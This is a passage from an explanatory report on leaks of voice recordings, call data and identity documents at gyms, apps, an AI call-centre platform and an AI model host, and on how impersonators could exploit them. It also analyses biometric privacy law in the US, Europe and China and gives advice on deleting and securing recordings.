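He does not say how long the recordings were or how many people they covered, though even a short voicemail can be enough for an instant clone. For many callers, the recordings gave a name as well as a labelled file would, because people introduce themselves when they leave a message.

The gym staff were probably in more danger than the members. Fowler heard employees call the client services department and give their name, gym number and personal password before asking for a refund or a change to a member's account. In another recording, a manager gave a security company a password so that it would switch off a gym's alarm for testing. Anyone who heard those calls could have repeated the passwords in their own voice. Fowler points out that the members' messages would also have helped a fraudster without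 any cloning, because a caller who claims to be from the gym and knows about a recent billing complaint is easy to believe.

To find out whose database it was, Fowler first wrote to the head office of a large fitness brand, which replied that it did not record calls but that some of its independent franchisees used an outside contractor to do so. An internal investigation led to Hello Gym, which closed the database within hours of learning about it. Fowler doesn't know how long it had been open or whether anyone else had found it, and he notes that only an examination of the company's own systems could establish this.

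Abceed, a Japanese app for learning English, exposed a much larger collection through a misconfigured storage folder on Google's cloud service. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 46 million files in it, totalling nearly 10 terabytes. Most were recordings of users practising English. TechRadar's *English learning app used by Sony and Paramount put millions of users* puts the number of users at around five million. The leak became public in late March 2026, at about the same time as the unrelated leak at Mercor. *Data leak and document security breach*, from Compare the Cloud, adds that anyone with the right web address could open the files, that the company closed the folder after Cybernews contacted it, and that the company has not commented publicly. Neither TechRadar nor Compare the Cloud reports how long the files were exposed.

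The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much speech each learner lost. Ten terabytes divided by 46 million files is about 220 kilobytes per file, which holds around 7 seconds of uncompressed speech at the quality that speech software commonly uses, or twice that with light compression. The five million users therefore lost an average of about nine files each, containing one to two minutes of speech, which is enough for a fine-tuned clone. People who practised every day must have left far more than people who tried the app once.

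But neither outlet mentions names, phone numbers or e-mail addresses among the files. Without them, a thief would not know whose voices were in the millions of recordings. The learners were also speaking English, many of them haltingly, so a clone might be less convincing when speaking Japanese to a learner's parents. Compare the Cloud notes that the recordings may have caught private conversations in the background, which could identify some of the speakers.

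The Cybernews researchers also suggested that fraudsters could use a learner's voice without knowing the learner's name. Fraudsters who invent a person, for example to court a victim online before proposing a fake investment, could give that person the learner's voice and accent. This would not be impersonation of the learner in the usual sense, since the victim has never heard of them, but their voice would still be used in a crime.

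Neon, an app that paid people to record their phone calls and sold the audio to AI companies, leaked fewer recordings but far more information with them. In September 2025, about a week after its launch, TechCrunch reporters found that any logged-in user could access other users' calls. Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered* lists recordings, transcripts, users' phone numbers and the numbers they had called among the exposed data. The times and lengths of calls were also exposed, according to CyberInsider's *Call recording app Neon exposed all user communications in major leak*.

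The recordings were exposed because the company's servers required users to log in but did not verify that the person requesting a recording was the person who had made it. The servers also provided links to the raw audio that worked for anyone who had them, as described in SC Media's *Neon call recording app shut down after data exposure*. The founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down after TechCrunch contacted him. He told users that the service was pausing but did not tell them about the flaw.

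The list of numbers called makes this leak especially dangerous for its size. Each number belongs to somebody who has spoken with the user and may know their voice well, so an intruder would have had a voice sample, a likely victim, a way to reach that victim and a transcript of the pair's last conversation. Phone numbers are also often easy to trace to names. None of the larger leaks is known to have exposed all of this together for ordinary conversations. It is not known whether anyone besides the reporters found the flaw.

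An iPhone call-recording app with more than a million downloads made the same mistake before Neon. It released a user's recordings to anyone who supplied that user's phone number, as Malwarebytes describes in *iPhone app exposed other people’s call recordings*.

### Ten million conversations without sound

Some accounts of leaked voices include a breach in the Middle East that probably involved no voice recordings. On 8 October 2024 the security company Resecurity found somebody selling data from a large AI-powered call-centre platform, which it did not name. Loveland (2024), Resecurity's chief operating officer, writes in *Cybercriminals Are Targeting AI Agents and Conversational Platforms* that the intruder had entered the platform's management dashboard, which held more than 10,210,800 conversations between consumers, human operators and AI agents. Loveland mentions that the stolen material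 included national identity documents, but does not mention audio.

The seller's advertisement also suggests that the leak did not include ten million recorded phone calls, since a seller who had them would surely have advertised them. TechRadar's *Millions of conversations leaked after AI call center hacked*, which places the platform in Saudi Arabia, reports that the seller offered "10m+ chat messages", data on a million end users and gigabytes of documents that customers had attached to their chats. If the ten million are single messages, as advertised, they amount to about ten per user, which is much less material than ten million conversations would contain.

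The seller asked for $15,000, or 1.5 cents per user, and offered access to the administrators' panel and an engineer's private-network login as a bonus. This suggests that the intruder had obtained an employee's credentials. But Resecurity has not published a definite cause, and Loveland's list of the techniques involved also includes an attack on publicly reachable software.

The leaked chats were still useful for impersonation, though mostly for impersonating the companies. Loveland warns that an intruder could take over a live conversation, since customers of such platforms are used to being passed from a bot to a human operator. The customer would already be talking to their bank on its own website, with no unfamiliar voice to raise suspicion. Resecurity alerted the platform and worked with law enforcement to end the intrusion, but this did not remove the copies the seller already had.

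### Licence photographs and uploaded faces

Drivers who sign up with Uber upload a picture of their driving licence to prove their identity. In October 2026 an intruder reached these pictures through Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) puts the total at 149,346 people, based on Uber's filings with state authorities. The intruder took their names, postal addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers along with the images.

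This breach also involved stolen credentials. Fireworks says it found unauthorised use of internal credentials on 6 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). Michal Komorski, a former driver, says in a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder used these credentials to reach the settings of some customers' accounts, where programs keep the keys they use to open other services. According to Uber's filings, somebody used Fireworks's credentials to open Uber's cloud storage on 7 October. Uber found out a couple of days later and cut its connections to Fireworks.

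If both companies' dates are right, the intruder opened the licences a day after Fireworks noticed that something was wrong. A quicker warning might have prevented this, but the dates alone don't show whether Fireworks knew by then that Uber's data was at risk.

The thieves may not have wanted the licences. Fireworks blames a group that breaks into companies to sell access to their language models, though Bot Mutiny could not verify this. Uber has found no misuse of the data so far, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*.

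The leak exposed one small, front-facing portrait of each driver, which gives face-generating software little to work with. But the link between that face and a name is very strong, because a government has confirmed it. An impersonator could also use the licence image unaltered wherever a company accepts a picture of a licence as proof of identity.

Cybernews found another open storage folder, which held 1.5 million photographs from users of an app that restyled photos and videos with AI. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026), the folder seemed to contain every file uploaded since the app's launch in June 2023. Users who uploaded several photos or a video may have exposed their faces from many angles, whereas a single licence picture shows only one.

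### What thieves have done with the data

Nobody has publicly traced an impersonation to any of these leaks. Mercor and Uber both report no evidence of misuse, and Fowler says he is describing hypothetical risks to gym members. This is only mildly reassuring. A mother who gets a call in her son's cloned voice can't tell whether the clone came from a job interview, a voicemail or a holiday video, and the police seldom can either. A company looking for misuse can check its own systems and perhaps watch criminal forums, but it won't hear about such calls.

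The voice frauds that Fowler lists from elsewhere are not evidence of leaked collections. He names the source of the voice in only one of them, a 2025 case in which a Florida woman sent $15,000 to criminals who had cloned her daughter's voice from social media videos.

Where the thieves' intentions are known or suspected, they had simpler ways to make money than cloning strangers one at a time. Lapsus$ is an extortion gang, the seller in the Middle East wanted a quick sale, and Fireworks believes its intruders were after access to AI models. Cloning could become more attractive to thieves as cloning and calling get easier to automate, and the stolen files will still exist then.

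### Recurring causes

| Holder | What leaked | Amount per person | Link to a name | Cause | Length of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2026 | Confirmed: personal data of unspecified types. Claimed: interview videos, passports, user database | Not disclosed | Very strong, if the claim is true | Malicious code in LiteLLM | 24–30 March |
| Hello Gym, 2025 | 1,605,345 calls and voicemails | Not disclosed | Strong when callers gave their names | Database without a password | Unknown |
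| Abceed, 2026 | Over 46 million files, mostly learners' speech | One to two minutes (estimate) | None reported | Misconfigured cloud storage | Unknown |
| Neon, 2025 | Calls, transcripts, phone numbers | Depends on calls recorded | Phone numbers of both parties | No check on who requested a recording | About a week at most |
| Middle East platform, 2024 | Over 10.2 million conversations and identity documents; no audio reported | About ten messages (estimate) | Very strong where customers attached documents | Intruder in the management dashboard | Unknown |
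| Fireworks AI, for Uber, 2026 | Licence images of 149,346 people | One licence | Very strong | Stolen credentials | From 7 October, for about two days |

The two largest sets of recordings and the 1.5 million photographs were exposed because their holders left them in storage open to anyone. Exploiting this fault takes no skill, and the holder usually cannot tell afterward who accessed the files. In all three cases an outsider discovered the fault and the holder closed it quickly, in Hello Gym's case within hours. The fault was evidently easy to fix, and any of the holders could have found it earlier by trying to open the files without logging in.

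In Hello Gym's case and most of the others, the weak point was a company or piece of software that the people in the recordings had probably never heard of. Uber's drivers gave their licences to Uber, and gym members phoned their gym. The fitness brand that Fowler contacted held no recordings itself and needed an investigation to find out who did. An outside vendor also holds many clients' data in one place. The seller in the Middle East advertised data from a thousand business customers, all taken in a single break-in. Mercor was itself a vendor to the AI laboratories, and it was breached through software one step further down the supply chain.

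Long retention made some of these leaks much larger than necessary. A 2020 voicemail about a gym membership was unlikely to be useful to the gym by 2025, and the photo app seems to have kept every picture long after its user had received the edited version. Old files expose people who stopped using a service years ago, and they add to the recorded speech of those who still use it. A caller whose single message was too short for a fine-tuned clone may have left enough speech after five years of calls. But short retention would not have protected Neon's users, whose recordings were only days old.

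Companies often collected the identity documents for a check that takes a few minutes. A recruiter needs to see a candidate's passport, and Uber needs to see a driver's licence, but a copy kept after the check is mostly useful to thieves. If the copy is stored with a recording, a thief can also identify the speaker. Abceed's leaked files contained enough speech to make good clones of the learners' voices, but a thief's main obstacle would have been identifying the learners, because as far as anyone has reported, nothing in the files gave their names. A Mercor contractor whose interview leaked along with a passport would not have that protection.

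## Which recordings the law protects and what it requires

The best-known biometric privacy laws would probably not have covered most of the recordings that Hello Gym and Neon exposed. These laws protect voiceprints and leave recordings to weaker or more general rules. A company can therefore hold enough audio to clone thousands of people's voices without meeting the strictest requirements, even though a recording is usually more useful to an impersonator than a voiceprint.

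### A recording or a voiceprint

In the United States, most lawsuits over voiceprints rely on the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). It defines a biometric identifier as a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs and does not mention voice recordings. The Act also covers any information based on such an identifier and used to identify someone. It doesn't define a voiceprint, as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* notes, so judges have had to decide what the word means.

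Article 4(14) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, if the result can uniquely identify that person. Article 9 forbids companies from processing certain kinds of sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This prohibition covers biometric data only when the purpose of processing it is to uniquely identify someone.

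An ordinary recorded call isn't biometric data under Article 4(14), because nobody has extracted the speaker's characteristics from it. A bank's voiceprint meets both definitions. The speaker embedding that a cloning service computes probably counts as biometric data, because it could be used to identify the speaker. But Article 9 may not apply, because the service computes the embedding to imitate the speaker rather than identify them.

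California came closest to covering the recording itself. The older version of its consumer privacy law, quoted in JD Supra's *Is the CCPA's definition of "biometric information" broader*, counted voice recordings as biometric information if a voiceprint "can be extracted" from them, which is true of nearly any clear recording of speech. Since 2023, the definition has covered only characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity, so it excludes voicemails that a gym keeps only to settle billing disputes.

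Illinois legislators singled out biometrics in 2008 because, they wrote, a stolen Social Security number can be changed, but a person whose biometrics are compromised "has no recourse". This is a better argument for protecting recordings than voiceprints, because a bank can replace a voiceprint. But the legislators were thinking about fingerprint readers in grocery shops and school cafeterias, and few people then expected that thirty seconds of audio would be enough to imitate someone.

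The table applies the two laws to the six kinds of collection described earlier.

| Collection | Illinois Act | GDPR Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice bank | Hospital patients' data exempt; commercial services unsettled | Applies if the recording reveals an illness |
| Biometric enrolment | Applies to the voiceprint, but not if a bank or public body holds it | Applies to the voiceprint |
| Call-centre audio | Applies only if software computes a voiceprint | Applies only if software identifies callers by voice |
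| Recorded job interviews | Applies only if software measures the face or voice | Applies only if the measurements serve to identify people |
| AI training data | Disputed in pending lawsuits | Usually does not apply to the audio |
| Private archive | Does not apply to plain recordings | Does not apply to a person's own household use |

In Europe, Article 9 also covers health data. If a voice bank labels a recording as the voice of a patient with motor neurone disease, the strict rules apply because of the diagnosis, not the voice.

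### What Illinois requires

Before a company obtains somebody's voiceprint, it must tell that person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. An employer may make signing the release a condition of the job.

The company must publish a schedule for destroying the data, and must destroy it when it has served its original purpose or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, and may share it only in a few situations, such as with the person's consent or under a warrant. It must also protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information such as account numbers and passcodes.

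The Illinois General Assembly exempted several of the most likely holders of voiceprints from the Illinois Act, including government agencies, their contractors, and financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which has its own privacy rules. A bank that recognises its customers by voice is therefore exempt. The Illinois Act also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, though the limits of this exemption are unclear. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that a federal appeals court revived a case against an eyewear company because the lower court needed more evidence on whether the exemption applied. A commercial service that clones the voices of ALS patients could face the same question.

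If a company violates someone's rights under the Act, that person can sue without showing that the violation harmed them. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court resolved years of uncertainty by deciding in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan of the same person gives rise to a separate claim. The hamburger chain, whose workers used their fingerprints to log in, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people.

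The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures of that data to the same recipient.

Suppose a company computes voiceprints from the calls of $N = 10{,}000$ Illinois customers without asking them, and each customer calls $k = 20$ times. With damages of $d$ per violation, the maximum total was $N \times k \times d$ before the amendment and is $N \times d$ after it.

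| Maximum for collection from 10,000 people | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment, 20 calls each | $200 million | $1 billion |
| After the amendment | $10 million | $50 million |

Also sending the voiceprints to an outside vendor would be a separate violation with its own award, doubling the figures in the bottom row. Sending them to a second vendor would add the same amount again.

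The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. On 1 April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it does. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which could have entitled him to $7.5 million, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Under the ruling he can recover at most $5,000 for the collection. The judges also read the amendment's words "at most" as allowing a smaller award, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

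Illinois state courts may not follow *Clay*, because a federal court's interpretation of state law doesn't bind them. The ruling could also send more cases to those courts. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs In On Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026) points out that companies can usually move a class action to federal court only if more than $5 million is at stake, and some cases no longer reach that sum. Still, experts expect the decision to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

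### How software turns a recording into a voiceprint

Most current lawsuits concern companies that never asked anyone to enrol a voice. The plaintiffs argue that ordinary software for transcribing speech, sorting calls or generating audio creates voiceprints as a by-product.

In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger says Meta took her voiceprint when she dictated messages, sent voice messages and made calls. Meta replied that the Act doesn't cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used hers to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused in May 2026 to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial, and unsealed the ruling in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026).

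Illston's test was whether Meta could identify the plaintiff from her voice data, even if it had never done so. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* describes the evidence that persuaded her there was a question for trial: links between recordings and user accounts, and systems that match data to people by probability. She also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment. But she declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint, and she has not found that Meta broke the law.

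Meta has won under the same test before, in *Zellmer*. An appeals court held that the Act did not apply to the "face signatures" that Meta computed from photographs, because the evidence showed that they could not identify anyone. An earlier order in the Delgado case by the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the decision.

A test based on what a holder is able to do fits the actual danger better, because a company that can link a voice to a name has usually stored everything a thief would need to do the same. Read literally, the test could cover almost any labelled archive, since anyone can download an encoder that recognises speakers. Illston did not read it that broadly, but a company that runs its recordings through a cloning model computes speaker embeddings and would struggle to argue that these could not identify anybody.

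Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that a similarly broad theory is proceeding against Apple as a class action. The plaintiffs say that, to recognise words, Siri turns every utterance into lists of numbers that could identify the speaker. Certification lets them sue on behalf of all the affected users, but it doesn't decide whether their claim is right. If they eventually win, many ordinary dictation programs could count as creating biometric data.

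Amazon faces a more conventional case over Alexa Voice ID, which is designed to tell users apart by voice. A federal judge has certified the class in that case too. According to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025, since updated), the parties had scheduled mediation for 29 October 2026 and had not settled by 7 October.

Two Illinois users sued Zoom on 25 September 2026 over AI Companion, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings. They say it tells speakers apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices. Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, describes how the plaintiffs tried to prove this. They recorded a meeting and gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom product for developers, along with short, unlabelled samples of the participants' voices recorded separately. Scribe matched each sample to the right person's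 speech throughout the meeting.

If the account is accurate, the test is good evidence that Scribe can recognise a voice it has heard in another recording. It is weaker evidence about AI Companion, since it depends on Zoom's reported statement that the two products use the same technology. The test also doesn't show that Zoom keeps the profiles after a meeting. The plaintiffs cite a Zoom patent that describes storing voiceprints alongside user accounts, but companies patent many things they never build. AI Companion's summaries attribute statements to named people, but Zoom could identify speakers by their logins and microphones without analysing their voices.

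Some guests in the test meeting had no Zoom account and saw only a notice that AI Companion was on. If the profiles are voiceprints, the notice would fall well short of a written release. According to the complaint, Zoom left the meeting's host to obtain consent, although it had warned investors in its annual reports about lawsuits under the Illinois Act. As of 30 September there was no settlement.

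Retailers and AI developers face similar claims. A lawsuit alleges that Walmart created voiceprints from customer service calls (Kimery, *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*, 2026). Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued six technology companies over the use of their voices to train AI (OECD, *Tech Giants Sued for Using Voiceprints to Train AI Without Consent*, 2026). By August there were nine defendants, including Samsung (OECD, *Tech Giants Sued for Using Voice Data to Train AI Without Consent*, 2026).

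The training cases matter most for impersonation, because some of the models generate speech. One complaint, Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), names Voicebox, a speech generator that Meta announced in 2023. The plaintiffs must convince a court that a company takes a person's voiceprint when it trains a model on their speech. This is not obvious, because a model trained on thousands of voices may not hold a retrievable record of any one of them, although developers often compute a speaker embedding for each recording during training.

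HireVue, which runs recorded job interviews for employers, has agreed to a $3.75 million settlement without admitting to breaking the law. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) estimates that each successful claimant will receive about $150. The lawyers may ask for a third of the fund, which would leave enough for at most about 16,700 payments of that size. The court gave preliminary approval in June 2026 and set the final hearing for 28 October.

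The settlement covers only candidates whose interviews involved certain models that allegedly analysed their faces or voices. Candidates whose interviews HireVue merely recorded get nothing, even though a recording of the same length and clarity would be equally useful to an impersonator.

### Other American rules

Texas also has a biometric law that lists voiceprints, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a company must destroy the data within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. The state has used the law to obtain far larger sums than any Illinois plaintiff has. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 over face recognition, which Loevy calls the largest privacy settlement any single state had obtained at the time.

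In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had collected voiceprints and face geometry through products such as Google Photos and Google Assistant, and had tracked people's location and private browsing. Google admitted no wrongdoing. Because the sum covered all these claims together, one cannot infer from it what Texas thought the voiceprints were worth.

Texas has also narrowed its law. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts the use of biometric data to develop and train AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. A voice-cloning model imitates people rather than identifying them, so its developer would probably be exempt, and the narrators suing in Illinois might have no case in Texas.

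Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies under their control. For biometric identifiers, "bulk" means data on more than 1,000 Americans. The rule bans sales but allows some other dealings, such as hiring a vendor, if the American company meets federal security requirements. It applies even to encrypted or anonymised data.

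This is one of the few American rules on who can obtain biometric data. But its definition covers voiceprints and facial images once somebody has enrolled them in a biometric system. A vendor that transcribes 100,000 customer calls in one of the listed countries may therefore not be handling biometric identifiers, although the rule may cover the calls for another reason, such as the financial or health details that customers mention.

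Federal law protects recordings of children under 13. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, any audio file that contains a child's voice is personal information, and an online service generally needs a parent's consent to collect it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. The Commission has since added voiceprints to the personal information covered, forbidden companies to keep children's data indefinitely, and required them to have a written security programme, with April 2026 as the deadline for most of these changes.

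The children's rule shows that a legislature or regulator can protect a recording without first deciding whether it is a voiceprint. The rule covers only services that are directed at children or know that a user is a child, and it protects children only until they turn 13, though an impersonator can use a teenager's recording just as easily in a call to a parent.

Adults have to rely on more general laws. Alexa users in Washington state accuse Amazon of misleading them about how it collects, uses and stores their recordings, which would violate the state's consumer protection law whether or not a recording is biometric data. In March 2026, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington granted part of Amazon's request to end the case before trial (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI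 Notetaker Suits* explains that lawsuits over AI notetakers such as Otter.ai have used wiretapping law, which concerns whether the speakers knew about the recording.

Cases under such laws often depend on what the user agreed to. Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* that Meta won a voiceprint case under California law in September 2026 because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the company to use his voice data.

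### Europe

In Europe, the GDPR still protects a recording that Article 9 does not cover, because it applies to all information about an identifiable person. A company that records calls needs a legal basis for doing so. It may use the recordings only for purposes compatible with the original one, must delete them when it no longer needs them, and must secure them in proportion to the risk. Regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles. Illinois's biometric law, by contrast, does not apply to a recording from which nobody has computed a voiceprint.

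The best-known European case about voices involved the British tax authority, HMRC. In January 2017 it began asking callers to repeat the phrase "my voice is my password" so it could recognise them on later calls. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that callers had no clear way to refuse. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office agreed that HMRC had not told callers enough about how it would use their voices or given them a proper chance to say no.

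In May 2019 the regulator gave HMRC 28 days to delete every voiceprint it held without explicit consent, about five million in total. HMRC kept around 1.5 million belonging to people who had agreed after it changed its procedure in October 2018. It paid no fine and could continue to use the system.

Nobody had alleged that the voiceprints were badly secured, but the order removed most of them, leaving less for a thief to take. Its effect on impersonation is less clear, because it did not cover recordings of the callers' conversations.

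Companies may process data covered by Article 9 without noticing, through the software they buy. According to Inside Privacy's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI-Based Voice Transcription*, Spain's regulator tells organisations to find out whether a transcription tool infers biometric identifiers, emotions or health from voices. They must also tell speakers whether anyone else may listen to the recordings, for example to improve the tool.

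The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal left the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) unchanged but added an exception to Article 9. The exception would let companies use biometrics to confirm a person's identity without explicit consent if the data, or the means of checking it, stayed under that person's sole control. For example, a phone could store its owner's voiceprint and send the bank only a yes or no. The exception would favor designs that keep voiceprints out of central databases.

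The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a holder who has no realistic means of identifying the person. This could matter more for recordings, because a company with millions of unlabelled voice clips might argue that the GDPR does not apply to the clips, even though a thief with other data could identify some of the speakers. Both changes need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so companies should check what those bodies have adopted before relying on either.

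On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, an American company that runs Outlier, a platform where freelancers produce AI training data. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who must pass an "invasive biometric verification" to earn money. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing a Reuters report, states that they submit identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm called Persona. The complaints say Scale repeats these checks without explanation.

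Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, and no regulator had found wrongdoing by early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). The company says that it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026).

This defence would be much stronger in Illinois, where an employer can require a signed release as a condition of the job. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if it is freely given, and regulators have long doubted that workers can give it freely when they would lose their income by refusing. The complaints are also more relevant to impersonation than most biometric cases, because they involve face videos stored with identity documents, the combination that the extortion gang claimed to have taken from Mercor.

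Even a successful complaint may be hard to enforce against a company outside Europe. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, and in October 2025 noyb then filed a criminal complaint against it in Austria. Clearview's executives could in theory go to prison under Austrian law, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

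### China protects the voice itself

Article 1023 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, extends the rules that protect a person's likeness to their voice. These rules forbid others to make or use someone's image without consent, including by forging it with technical means. Protection therefore depends on whether people can recognise the voice, even if no software has computed a voiceprint.

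The Beijing Internet Court applied this to a cloned voice in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave them to a software firm, which used them to build a synthetic voice that was later sold in an app. Yin found the voice circulating in videos she had never made.

The court decided that her rights extended to the synthetic voice because listeners could recognise it as hers. It also found that the media company's copyright in the recordings did not entitle it to let others make an AI version of her voice. The court awarded her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. A call centre or a recruiter in China would presumably face the same objection if it sold its recordings to the developer of a cloning model.

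China's Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive information partly by the harm that could easily follow if it leaked, and lists biometrics as an example. This harm test could plausibly cover a labelled archive of voice recordings, though the law does not name recordings. Anyone who holds sensitive information must have a specific and necessary purpose, take strict protective measures and, when relying on consent, obtain it separately from other permissions.

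A right in one's voice is most useful against an identifiable business with money. It gave Yin a remedy against companies that had openly sold a clone of her voice, but it would do little against a fraudster who used a stolen recording for one phone call and disappeared.

### Whether the laws change what companies hold

The best evidence that biometric laws change companies' behaviour comes from face recognition. Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois case over Facebook's face recognition, and a court approved the settlement in February 2021. That November Meta announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing uncertainty about regulation among its reasons. Sony has never sold its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces.

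The law also gives companies a reason to leave biometric data, such as voiceprints and face templates, on customers' own devices, where a breach of the company's servers can't expose it. Samsung won an Illinois case because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

HireVue's case is less clear. The company says it began to phase out the disputed models in 2020 and had retired them all by February 2023. The candidates did not sue until 2022, so their lawsuit can't have started the change, though the risk of such a suit might have. HireVue was also being publicly criticized at the time for judging candidates by their faces.

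Critics can reply that most of these cases are about missing paperwork. The security duty in the Illinois Act seldom seems to be the main issue. The plaintiffs in the Zoom suit rely on the rules about consent, retention policies and disclosure, as did the workers in *Clay*. Delgado originally also accused Meta of failing to protect her data, Courthouse News reported in 2024, but the argument since then has been about whether Meta had a voiceprint at all. A company that encrypts its voiceprints but forgets to get a release form signed can owe $1,000 per person, even if nobody has stolen the data.

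The forms do some good, because a company has to find out what data it collects and when it will delete it before it can tell customers. When Hello Gym's recordings were left exposed, the fitness brand had to investigate to trace the database that held them. The deletion deadline also directly limits what a thief can take. But consent does nothing to stop a theft once a customer has given it, and the Act's security standard depends on what is reasonable in the company's industry. If most call centres protect their data poorly, a call centre that does the same may be meeting the standard.

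Some laws punish weak security. In California, people can claim damages without proving a loss if thieves take certain unencrypted data because a business failed to take reasonable precautions. The law covers passport numbers and biometric data used to authenticate someone, but not ordinary voice recordings. If thieves took a passport number and the interview video stored with it in a breach like the one claimed at Mercor, only the passport number could support such a claim.

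The GDPR has no such gap, and at least one regulator has used it to fine a company for exposing recordings. In 2019 journalists found about 2.7 million recorded calls to a Swedish health advice line on a server that anyone could reach without a password. Two years later Sweden's data protection authority fined MedHelp, the company responsible for many of the calls, 12 million kronor (roughly $1.4 million at the time) for this and related failings. The authority did not have to decide whether any of the calls contained a voiceprint.

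In Illinois the distinction encourages companies to avoid holding voiceprints, which does little for security. A call centre worried about being sued can switch off the software that recognises callers and keep all its recordings. It would then hold no voiceprints and have no obligations under the Act, but a thief who broke in could still steal the recordings.

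## Keeping fewer recordings and storing the rest safely

Deletion is the most dependable data control because nobody can steal a deleted recording. But holders can delete only the recordings they know about, and many organisations keep audio in more places than they realise. The sensible order is to list the copies, rank them by danger, decide which to keep, and only then spend money on protecting those.

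### Finding the copies

A good way to find where recordings are kept is to follow a single one. In a call centre, the phone system sends each call to a recorder, which may pass it on to a transcription company and another that scores the agents' work. A backup system copies everything overnight. An analyst has probably downloaded a few hundred calls for a project, a developer has probably copied some to a test system, and somebody may have assembled a set to train a speech recogniser. Invoices are a useful cross-check, because most vendors that hold audio charge for it.

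Fowler recommends testing for misconfigured storage. The simplest test is to try opening each folder without logging in.

Some items on the list won't be recordings, such as trained voice clones. Saygili and colleagues write that their company deletes a customer's recordings seven days after training a fine-tuned clone. Deleting the recordings leaves the clone intact, because the trained voice is a separate file that the service loads from storage when someone uses it and also caches on disk. A thief would need the company's unreleased base model to use that file. If the company had fine-tuned an open model instead, the thief could download it.

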